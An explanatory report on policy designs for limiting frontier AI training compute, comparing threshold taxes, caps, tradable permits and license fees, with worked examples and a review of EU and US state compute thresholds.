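# Hybrid designs for limiting AI training compute: threshold taxes, license fees and tradable permits

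## Taxes, licenses and caps on training compute

Companies build advanced AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialized chips, and the computing power this takes is called "compute". Some governments already use the amount of compute behind a model to decide which developers must report to them. A government that wanted to go further and slow or steer frontier AI training could put a price on compute, for example through a tax, and let developers decide how much to buy. It could also limit the quantity directly, by requiring a license for training runs above a certain size or by capping the compute that a run, a company or the whole industry may use. A license is an official approval that the holder cannot sell.

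Hybrid designs combine a price with a limit. For example, a tax can apply only above a certain amount of compute, or a regulator can divide a cap into permits that firms buy and sell. Most of these designs are proposals from 2023 to 2026 that no legislature has enacted. They are hard to understand without knowing what a plain tax and a plain cap do and what the regulator would count.

### What regulators count

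Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled and the chip's rating to the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in current American state laws, would take 10,000 of these chips about a year, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

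Training compute here means the total FLOP used to train one model. Research compute is all the FLOP a company uses to develop AI, including experiments, failed runs and final training runs. Inference compute is the FLOP used to run a finished model for its users. A single chatbot request needs very little compute, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the inference total for a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. So a tax on every FLOP could fall mostly on the use of AI, while a tax on training compute alone would leave a developer's experiments untaxed.

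Even training compute has no agreed measure. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should do the same, partly because the known statistical relations between compute and performance concern pre-training. They add that fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behavior) usually increases compute by only about 1 percent, and by 14 percent in the largest case they knew of for a big model. Downstream firms also fine-tune the same model so often that re-measuring its compute each time would be impractical. But Heim and Koessler also report that such later improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their percentages date from 2024, before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from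 rewards for its own attempts, so I would not rely on them now.

Legislators have mostly chosen the wider count, as the laws below show. The choice matters more for a tax or a cap than for a reporting rule, because developers can use any FLOP the definition leaves out without paying the tax or counting it toward the cap.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to regulate than the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects, and a large training run needs thousands of them in a data center that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. A supplier can refuse to sell chips to someone, a handful of firms dominate several steps of their manufacture, and computing power is easy to measure. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can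 estimate the compute of a run before it starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

Under regularities known as scaling laws, a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute grows along with data and model size. Training compute is therefore relevant to risk, because more capable models tend to be more dangerous if they are misused or fail. But it is only a rough guide, since a small specialized model can be dangerous, a large one can be harmless, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months.

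For these reasons Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer inspection. They think compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. A tax or cap on compute goes well beyond that advice, since it restricts the proxy itself. The best defense is probably that a tax or cap has a different purpose. A government that wants to slow the whole field doesn't need to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of compute policy, though they note that they disagree among themselves about which uses are desirable.

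### Thresholds now in law

The European Union has the lower of the two main thresholds. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the consequences. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

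A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify which models are general-purpose. It is only indicative, and providers of general-purpose models mainly have to supply documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

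American law uses a figure ten times as high. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reporting above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it on taking office. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as following a shared template. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes these laws as centering on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

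All three combine the compute threshold with a test of company size. In New York, every developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report, and developers with revenue of $500 million or more have heavier duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York originally defined that upper tier by compute as well. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state switched to California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

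Illinois went furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the governor's signature, developers' duties depend on a compute count that includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Any developer above 10^26 operations must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models and, from 2027, file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. That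 last duty resembles registration and is the closest thing to a license in these laws, but filing does not mean that an official has approved a training run.

No equivalent federal statute exists. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), a House bill called the FRONTIER Act would cover developers who train models above 10^26 operations, and its sponsors are rewriting it so that stronger state laws would stay in force. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that an executive order on voluntary oversight of frontier models leaves the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency.

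None of these thresholds puts a price on a FLOP or caps the total, but they suggest that fixed numbers can become outdated. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure and that it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can legally change the number, but the consolidated text of late July still contained the old one. A tax threshold or a cap would probably be harder to revise, since more money would depend on it.

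### What a tax and a limit each leave uncertain

With a tax, the government knows what a unit of compute will cost but not how much developers will buy. If training is more profitable than officials assumed, developers pay the tax and train more.

How much this matters depends on what the tax is for. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute gains and losses, and to pay for regulators. An unexpected rise in compute brings in extra revenue, which helps with redistribution and paying regulators, but it may be the outcome a corrective tax was meant to prevent. Faivre and Cen point out that taxes have practical advantages, since tax offices and company accountants already know how to run them and the US Senate can pass tax bills by simple majority. They concede that companies may look for low-tax jurisdictions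 and move computation abroad. A cap in one country would give companies the same incentive to move.

A cap reverses the uncertainty. If the government can enforce the limit, it knows how much compute developers will use, but not what they give up by stopping there. They might forgo a marginally better chatbot or a very valuable drug-discovery model.

If developers need a license to train above 10^26 FLOP, the regulator knows the maximum size of an unlicensed run, but not what it costs a developer to meet the license conditions or stay below the threshold. The regulator also does not know the industry's total training compute, which depends on the number of runs as well as their size. Because developers cannot sell licenses, one with little use for a license cannot transfer it to another with more use for it.

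### Three developers

An invented example illustrates the difference, and later sections apply each hybrid design to it. It has three developers, A, B and C. One unit of compute is 10^27 FLOP and costs $1bn. Each additional unit is worth less to a developer than the one before. If a developer already uses q units, the next unit is worth $(9 − q)bn to A, $(7 − q)bn to B and $(5 − q)bn to C. For now, it doesn't matter whether a developer uses its units on one training run or several.

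Without any policy, each developer buys compute until the next unit is worth only the $1bn it costs. A stops at 8 units, B at 6 and C at 4, for a total of 18. If the government wants a total of 12, it could cap each developer at 4 units. C would have used 4 anyway and loses nothing, but A, at 4 units, would still gain $5bn from another one. The equal split reduces the value of compute minus its cost by $8bn for A and $2bn for B.

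Now suppose the developers can trade permits. Each receives four, and each permit allows the use of one unit of compute. C sells two to A, so the three developers use 6, 4 and 2 units. One more unit would then be worth $3bn to each of them. Since the compute itself costs $1bn per unit, a permit sells for $2bn. The trade raises A's output by $8bn and lowers C's by $4bn, a gain of $4bn with no change in total compute. A and C share this gain equally at that permit price, and the cost of restraint falls from $10bn to $6bn.

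A flat tax of $2bn a unit has the same effect. Each developer pays $3bn a unit including the tax, stops buying when the next unit is worth $3bn, and ends up with 6, 4 or 2 units. If the government knows how much each developer values compute, it can choose a tax that matches any cap, and that tax equals the price at which permits would trade. The two policies then differ only in who gets the money. The tax raises $24bn, as would an auction of 12 permits, whereas free permits leave that sum with the developers.

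The match no longer holds if the government is wrong about the values. For example, better algorithms might raise the value of every unit by $3bn for all three developers after the government has set its policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Total units | Tax or permit price | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | none | none |
| Cap of 12, equal shares, no trade | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | none | $10bn |
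| Cap of 12 with trade | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | $2bn | $6bn |
| Tax of $2bn a unit | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | $2bn | $6bn |
| After the rise in value: no policy | 11 | 9 | 7 | 27 | none | none |
| After the rise: cap of 12 with trade | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | $5bn | $37.5bn |
| After the rise: tax of $2bn a unit | 9 | 7 | 5 | 21 | $2bn | $6bn |

The cap still holds compute at 12 units, but the permit price climbs to $5bn and the developers forgo $37.5bn of value where they had forgone $6bn. Under the tax they forgo $6bn as before, and compute rises to 21 units, more than they used before there was any policy. (The cap holds FLOP and not capability. If algorithms really do improve at the pace of a doubling every nine months, 12 units in three years' time will do the work of 192 today.)

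### Which mistake costs more

Whether 12 or 21 units is the worse outcome depends on the harm that the extra compute does. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the general answer in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He assumed that a regulator must choose its tax or its cap before it learns the true costs, and cannot adjust afterwards. Applied to compute, with straight-line curves, his result reads:

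Δ = σ² (c − b) / (2c²)

Here Δ is the expected advantage of the tax over the cap, in money. The variance σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the value of compute to developers. The slope b is how fast the harm from each additional unit of compute rises as total compute grows. The slope c is how fast the cost of giving up one more unit rises as developers cut back further. On average, the tax does better if c is larger than b, and the cap does better if b is larger.

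If the value of compute turns out to be higher than expected by an amount s, total compute rises by s/c under the tax and stays the same under the cap. The ideal response is between the two, a rise of s/(b + c), because the extra value justifies more compute only until the growing harm outweighs it. Missing the ideal by x units causes a loss of ½(b + c)x². The formula comes from calculating this loss for each policy, taking the difference, and averaging over the possible surprises.

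In the three-developer example, each $1bn increase in the price of compute makes every developer give up one unit, or three in total, so c is 1/3. The surprise s is $3bn. If each unit does $2bn of harm however many there are, b is zero and the ideal total is 21 units. The tax produces exactly that total, while the cap loses $13.5bn. If instead the harm of a further unit is $2bn at 12 units and grows by $1bn with each additional unit, the ideal total is 14.25. The cap then falls 2.25 units short and loses about $3.4bn, while the tax overshoots by 6.75 units and loses about $30.4bn.

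If harm rises steeply with compute use, even a modest overshoot can be disastrous, so a cap that fixes the quantity is worth a high cost. A tax is safer when the cost of restraint rises steeply as developers cut compute, because a large error in the tax rate changes the quantity only a little, while a slightly too tight cap becomes ruinously expensive. Uncertainty about the level of harm does not by itself favor either policy, since developers respond to their own costs and would use the same amount of compute under both.

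Nobody can measure the two slopes directly, so it is unclear which case describes AI. One argument that harm rises steeply starts from the jumps in ability that researchers have observed as models grow. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If a dangerous ability appeared in the same way, harm would rise sharply at some level of compute, and a cap below that level would be very valuable. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing test scores and that the underlying improvement is gradual. The article argues that all-or-nothing results are often what matters in practice. But even a real jump helps a regulator only if it has some idea of the level at which the jump occurs, and algorithmic progress lowers that level every year.

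A further complication seems to me more important for AI than either slope.

 

The form of Weitzman's formula given above assumes that surprises about value and surprises about harm are unrelated. Better algorithms plausibly raise both, because they make each FLOP more useful and more dangerous. Suppose that in the first case, where harm is a flat $2bn a unit, the new algorithms add $3bn to both the value and the harm of every unit. The ideal total is still 12. The cap achieves it exactly, while the tax, which was ideal in the original case, allows nine units too many. If the surprise is purely commercial, such as a new market for a harmless product, the original result in favor of the tax still holds.

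The formula also fails when compute turns out to be worth much less than expected. If each unit were worth $3bn less, the developers would want only 9 units in total, so the cap of 12 would not bind and permits would be worthless. The tax would reduce compute to 4 units and drive C out.

Wrong estimates would do less harm if the regulator could revise its policy every month, because it could see the error from a jump in the permit price or in the amount of taxed compute, and respond. Judging by the European threshold, revisions will probably be slower, so the choice of policy has to allow for surprises in advance. Hybrid designs try to reduce the difference between the outcomes of a tax and a cap. A cap with a safety valve, under which the regulator sells extra permits at a fixed price, acts as a cap after a small surprise and as a tax after a large one. A tax that starts above a compute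 threshold exempts small developers, but it gives larger ones a reason to stop just below it or to split one run into several.

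## A tax on training runs above a compute threshold

The case for taxing large training runs dates from about 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made it in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* in reply to Brian Slesinsky, who had suggested a small tax on every API call (a request that a program sends to a language model) to discourage people from running models in automatic loops. Mowshowitz objected that this tax would fall on ordinary use, where he saw little danger, and would make training more dangerous. If every call costs extra, customers want each call to do as much as possible, which gives developers a reason to build the most powerful model they can instead of several small ones that call each other.

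Mowshowitz wanted to tax training instead, with a tax that more than doubles when the size of the run doubles. He also thought this would be easier to enforce. A tax office is unlikely to notice every company that runs a model on its own machines. Large training runs are easier to find, and as a last resort an inspector can ask whether anyone paid the tax on a model already in use. He did not specify a rate or threshold.

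A more detailed design from the same period taxes a model's size multiplied by its training data:

Φ(P, D) = max(γ × P × D − E, 0)

Tax = Φ(P, D₁) − Φ(P, D₀)

P is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. D₀ and D₁ are the bytes of data the model has been trained on before and after the taxed training. The rate γ can differ by type of data, such as text or images. E is an exemption, the sum that a bill must exceed before anyone pays. The original design calls it a "cap", although it doesn't limit anything.

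Taxing model size multiplied by the amount of training data keeps the tax low for small, narrow models. A rate that charges $1bn for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would charge 73 cents for a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, even with no exemption. A flat charge per byte would fall heavily on researchers in fields such as genomics, who often run small models on very large datasets.

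For language models, training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so this formula comes close to a tax on FLOP above a threshold. FLOP is probably the better base, since a count of bytes can miss repeated passes over the same data. The subtraction in the second line is worth keeping with either base, because someone who continues to train an existing model then pays only for what they add, and a developer who trains in stages owes the same total as one who trains all at once.

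The two early proposals differ on how steeply the tax should rise. The data tax is proportional, for a good reason. Suppose officials believe that a dangerous model needs a certain number of parameters, and they set the tax at that size to an unaffordable $1 trillion. Then someone builds the same model with half the parameters. A proportional tax falls to $500bn, which is still unaffordable, but a steep exponential tax might fall by a factor of a million, to $1m. A steep schedule therefore works only if officials know quite precisely where the danger starts. A tax that rises with the square of the size would fall to $250bn, so this objection does not rule out a mild version of Mowshowitz's steeper tax.

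AI tax bills had reached Congress by 2026, but none taxed training runs above a compute threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders's June bill uses a training-compute threshold to help define which companies count as AI businesses, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Its tax is a one-time transfer of half the company's equity, for companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts, so the size of a run doesn't affect the rate. Representative Casar's bill would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The "compute tax" that the Reason Foundation argues against in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* would apply to every unit of computation, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) likewise mentions a tax on all the FLOP a company uses. Faivre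 and Cen suggest frontier training compute as a possible base for a tax that pays for oversight, but they don't work out a rate schedule. The closest recent proposal is in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, which recommends a progressive tax on a company's research compute beneath a hard cap.

### Taxing the excess or the whole run

A legislature that sets a compute threshold must also decide how much of a run above it to tax. It can tax only the FLOP beyond the threshold, as with income tax brackets, or every FLOP in the run.

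In the three-developer example, suppose that A, B and C each put all their compute into one run, that the threshold is 5 units per run and that the tax rate is $2bn a unit. If the tax covers only the excess, each unit after the fifth costs $3bn, made up of $1bn for the compute and $2bn in tax. A stops at 6 units. B would have used 6 without the tax, but its sixth unit is worth more than $1bn and less than $3bn, so it stops at 5. C still uses 4, as it would without the tax. Total compute is 15 units, and the government collects $2bn from A.

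If the tax covers the whole run, the first FLOP beyond 5 units triggers a $10bn bill. A's best choice above the threshold is still 6 units, but after paying $12bn in tax it would be $9.5bn worse off than at 5. So A stops at 5 as well. The total is 14 units and the revenue is zero.

Both versions cause bunching, the clustering of firms just below a threshold. Economists call the first kind of threshold a kink, because the tax rate changes there, and the second a notch, because the total tax bill jumps. A notch gives firms a much stronger incentive to stay below the threshold. A would cross the notch only if the rate were below about $0.6bn a unit.

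The tax on the excess spares C, but it reduces compute only half as much as a flat tax of $2bn on every unit would, and it raises a twelfth of the revenue. The lost revenue is a serious defect only if the government wanted the money. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, observe that AI taxes in general face this conflict. A tax that sharply reduces the taxed activity also shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

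Surprises also affect the versions differently. The last column of this table shows total compute if better algorithms raise the value of every unit by $3bn, as in the earlier comparison of taxes and caps. The rising tax, one possible reading of Mowshowitz's idea, has no threshold and charges $0.25bn times the square of the run's size in units.

| Tax | A | B | C | Total units | Revenue | Cost of restraint | Total after the rise in value |
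|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, $2bn a unit | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | $24bn | $6bn | 21 |
| On the excess over 5 units | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 | $2bn | $2.5bn | 21 |
| On the whole run above 5 units | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | $0 | $5bn | 15 |
| Rising with the square of size | 5.3 | 4 | 2.7 | 12 | $12.9bn | $6.4bn | 18 |
| On the excess, with split runs | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | $0 | $0 | 27 |

After the rise in value, the tax on the excess allows as much compute as the flat tax, because all three developers now want to reach the threshold or pass it. The whole-run tax behaves almost like a cap of 5 units per run, but it fails suddenly. If the value of compute rises by a little more, about $3.5bn a unit, paying the tax becomes worthwhile for A, which jumps from 5 units to about 9.5. A regulator watching A's runs would get no warning, since A would stay at 5 until then. The rising tax causes no such jump, and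 it lets compute grow by 6 units, compared with 9 under the flat tax.

### Splitting runs

The example so far assumes that each developer trains a single model. If A instead trains two models of 4 units and B trains two of 3, no run crosses the threshold. Compute goes back to 18 units and revenue to zero, whichever version of the tax applies.

This assumes that two smaller models are worth as much as one large model with the same total compute. Under the tax on the excess, A still gains from splitting unless splitting reduces the value of its compute by more than about a tenth. B loses only $0.5bn by stopping at 5 units, so a reduction of just over 2 percent would be enough to keep it from splitting.

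The assumption is reasonable for a company that wants separate products anyway, such as a coding model and a video generator. It fails when the company wants a single frontier model, because the scaling laws imply that each half-size model would make more errors than the full-size one. A developer could train specialized models separately and combine their answers, but this probably would not recover everything a single large run would have learned.

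Whether splitting defeats the tax depends on the government's aim. If the aim was to discourage the most capable models, the tax succeeded when A trained two smaller ones instead. Mowshowitz expected that people who avoided a training tax would do so in ways that he and his readers would probably prefer. If the aim was to reduce the industry's total compute, the tax has achieved nothing.

Rules on cumulative compute stop one version of the trick, in which a developer trains a model to 4 units, pauses, and then adds 2 more. The European AI Act counts all the computation meant to improve a model before its release, and its recitals list pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Under such a rule, the model would count as 6 units. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was looser because it would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was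 already over the threshold (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

Pistillo and Villalobos don't want to count all fine-tuning either, because tens of thousands of modified models circulate and most of the changes are trivial. They would count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, either at once or in total. They get this figure from scaling-law data, in which about 14.4 percent more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from noise. That threshold is sensible for a reporting rule, but in a tax it would give every developer some untaxed compute, since B could train to 5 units and then fine-tune with up to 0.75 more.

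Cumulative rules of this kind do not cover two models that a company trains independently. To cover them, the government would have to add up all of the company's runs. A's two models would then count as 8 units, and a tax on the excess over 5 would bring A back down to 6. The tax would apply to companies instead of training runs, so companies would have a reason to set up subsidiaries.

### Getting the same capability from less training

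Above the threshold, the tax raises the price of a unit of training compute from $1bn to $3bn but doesn't change the price of inference compute. So developers have a reason to train less and use more compute for each answer, for example by having the finished model generate many answers and keeping the best.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute by spending 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute on each request as a model with an efficient balance of size and data needs. Beyond that, the gains mostly level off, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. If the general estimate held at the scale of the three-developer example, a model trained with just under 5 units could perform like one trained with almost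 500.

These figures are rough because they rest on experiments from 2022 to 2024, before most of the work on models that reason at length before answering, and because the amount of training compute that extra inference compute could replace varied from test to test. In one mathematics test, making ten times as many attempts improved performance about as much as using five times as much training compute. In a coding test, a thousandfold increase in inference compute had the same effect as a little more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

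Cost is the main limit on replacing training compute with extra compute per request. If each request needs hundreds of times more compute, a chatbot with millions of users becomes too expensive to run. The expense may not matter much for a small number of valuable requests, which could include those used for a cyberattack or the developer's own AI research. The substitution therefore probably weakens the tax most in the uses that would worry a cautious government, and least in the mass market.

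Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting the extra inference compute toward the training threshold. They would count a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses a thousand times the efficient amount per request as a 10^26 FLOP model. This rule would be awkward for a tax because the developer would owe money for training according to how people later used the model, and nobody would know the amount when the run began. Pistillo and Villalobos also expect the rule to be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, because hundreds of fairly small models could be candidates.

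A separate tax on use might work better. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* for a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and they are open to combining it with a tax on FLOP. But their tax would apply only to final consumers, so it would not cover a developer's heavy use of its own model for research.

Developers can also save training compute by reusing older models. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut compute by up to a factor of ten, though in one of the experiments they cite the saving was 60 percent. Another method builds a trained small model into a larger one before training continues, and saves 20 to 76 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold accordingly for models made with these methods. They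 also worry that a developer could train a huge model in secret, never release it, and sell only a small model distilled from it. A tax on training runs would handle this better than a rule that applies when a model reaches the market, because the developer would owe tax on the huge model even without releasing it. To collect the tax, officials would still have to discover the secret training run.

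### Changing the threshold over time

Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, a threshold of 5 units would have to fall to about 0.3 within three years to keep catching the same capability. Better algorithms also shrink the tax base. In an example from Irwin and colleagues, a developer that finds a way to produce the same output with half the FLOP pays half as much FLOP tax.

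Cheaper chips, by contrast, are a reason to raise the threshold. As compute gets cheaper, more companies can afford a 5-unit run, and a tax that once applied to one or two frontier developers starts to reach ordinary businesses. A government that wants to tax only the leaders has to keep raising the threshold, while one that wants to tax a fixed level of capability has to keep lowering it. The law should specify which aim the threshold serves. The AI Act allows the European Commission to amend its threshold in light of both better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Leddy reports that the Sanders bill requires the Commerce secretary to adjust its threshold every year for technological developments. An early draft of SB 1047 tried to hold capability constant by covering any model that developers could expect to perform as well as one trained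 with 10^26 operations in 2024.

A threshold could also follow the frontier automatically, without an annual decision by a minister. The argument for this is that risk from AI may not add up the way harm from carbon emissions does. A constant tax on each ton of carbon makes sense because a thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much harm as one. In AI, the first company to build a more capable model may create most of the new risk, and companies that catch up later add less. On that view, the tax should apply to models above, say, 30 percent of the size of the largest existing one, and should grow with the distance above that line. But the threshold would rise fastest when the leading companies are racing fastest, so a model that was taxable last year may be exempt this year even though it is no safer.

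### Compute prices and spending on safety

Developers also spend compute on making their models safe, and a tax could lead them to spend less on that. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) built a model of this problem in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Several developers race to build a new AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

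X_p and X_s are the compute that a developer uses for performance and for safety, and p is the resulting performance. s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive compute is in each use, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute. θ is the key parameter and measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster hurts every developer.

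When the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. This is because multiplying both kinds of spending by c multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α = β = 0.5, so that the critical value of θ is 1, and a price rise makes a developer halve all its spending. If θ is 2, a 90 percent chance of safety rises to about 93 percent, because the system is less powerful and so easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to about 88 percent, because the loss of safety work matters more. In the full model, developers can also change how they divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues found by computer that the condition still holds for many parameter values, but they did not prove it.

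So the case for a higher price depends on whether safety quickly gets harder as AI improves. There is little evidence on this. Jensen and colleagues mention one experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which counts somewhat against higher prices. But the harmlessness of a 2022 chatbot is a poor guide to whether anyone can control a much more capable system.

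A threshold tax also differs from the price rise in the model because it applies only to the largest runs. It is like a higher price for everyone combined with a discount for smaller developers. When θ is high in the model, the higher price helps but the discount does not, because helping the weaker competitor makes the race closer, and developers in a close race cut corners on safety. The net effect of a threshold tax is therefore unclear even when a higher compute price would help. Taxing only training runs might help, since safety experiments outside those runs would stay untaxed, whereas in the model the price of all compute rises.

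In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, Jensen does not find price changes alone especially promising as a way to improve safety. He thinks taxes or subsidies tied to what developers do, such as a discount for those who pass a safety audit, would probably work much better.

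## License fees that pay for the regulator

A government can also require developers who train above a compute threshold to get a license, and charge them a fee that covers the cost of examining them. The license, rather than the fee, limits training compute. The fee makes large training runs more expensive, but its rate depends on the regulator's budget and not on the harm a run might do.

The fee helps pay for the examiners that licensing requires. Examining frontier models takes rare technical skills, and a regulator with too few examiners will either approve applications with little scrutiny or delay every developer. Faivre and Cen argue for using AI taxes to fund oversight because monitoring, auditing and enforcement all need money that is hard to find, and governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI specialists. A tax on the AI sector, they say, would give regulators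 a steady source of revenue.

A corrective compute tax may raise less steady revenue than a cost-recovery fee, because it reduces the training it taxes. With a cost-recovery fee, the government sets the regulator's budget first and then divides it among the developers, so if they do less training, they pay more per unit of it.

The shortage of examiners already matters in the United States. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to two models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable and Mythos, and forced their removal from public access. The Center for American Progress calls this an emerging system of de facto licensing. If officials are going to decide which models the public can use, someone has to pay for examiners qualified to evaluate them.

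### How much developers would pay

If the regulator costs $100m a year and ten developers share the cost equally, each pays $10m, or 1 percent of the price of a $1bn training run. If an examiner costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and office space, $100m pays for 250 examiners, a large staff for ten regulated companies. But few developers would cancel a $1bn run because of a $10m fee.

In the three-developer example, A, B and C use 18 units of compute without any policy, so a fee that covers a $100m budget comes to about $5.6m a unit. At that fee, each developer uses about 0.006 units less, and total compute falls by less than 0.1 percent. Cutting the total to 12 units took a tax of $2bn a unit, 360 times as much.

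Any real slowdown would therefore come from the license, through refusals, safety conditions and waiting time. A's 8 units are worth $32bn more to it than they cost. If A discounts future income at 10 percent a year, a month's delay costs it about $270m. That is about six times the $44m A would pay toward the regulator's budget if developers paid in proportion to compute. So a large developer may well welcome a fee that pays for faster decisions.

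### The fee clauses in AI bills

The California Legislature removed the fee provisions from SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), while considering the bill. The July 2024 text would have created a Frontier Model Division to supervise developers. Every year, a senior officer of each developer would have had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company was complying. The division could have charged for each certification and levied other fees, provided that the total covered its reasonable costs and no more. The money would have gone into a separate fund, which the division could spend only when the legislature appropriated it. An earlier draft gave a similar power to charge fees to a division within the state's Department of Technology.

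The July text applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At the price used in the three-developer example, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, so the two thresholds are equivalent. If compute became cheaper, the cost test would exempt some developers above the compute threshold, and the rest would have to pay more. The division would have revised the compute threshold every year from 2027, so an agency funded by fees would have decided who paid them. The ban on collecting more than its costs removed most of its incentive to include more developers, though a longer list of developers could still have justified a bigger budget.

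The version of *SB 1047* that the California Legislature sent to the governor created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose members could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated. The section creating the board gave it no power to charge fees and no fund. The bill no longer included the division, as Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* also notes. Developers would still have faced audits, but the board would have depended on the state's ordinary budget.

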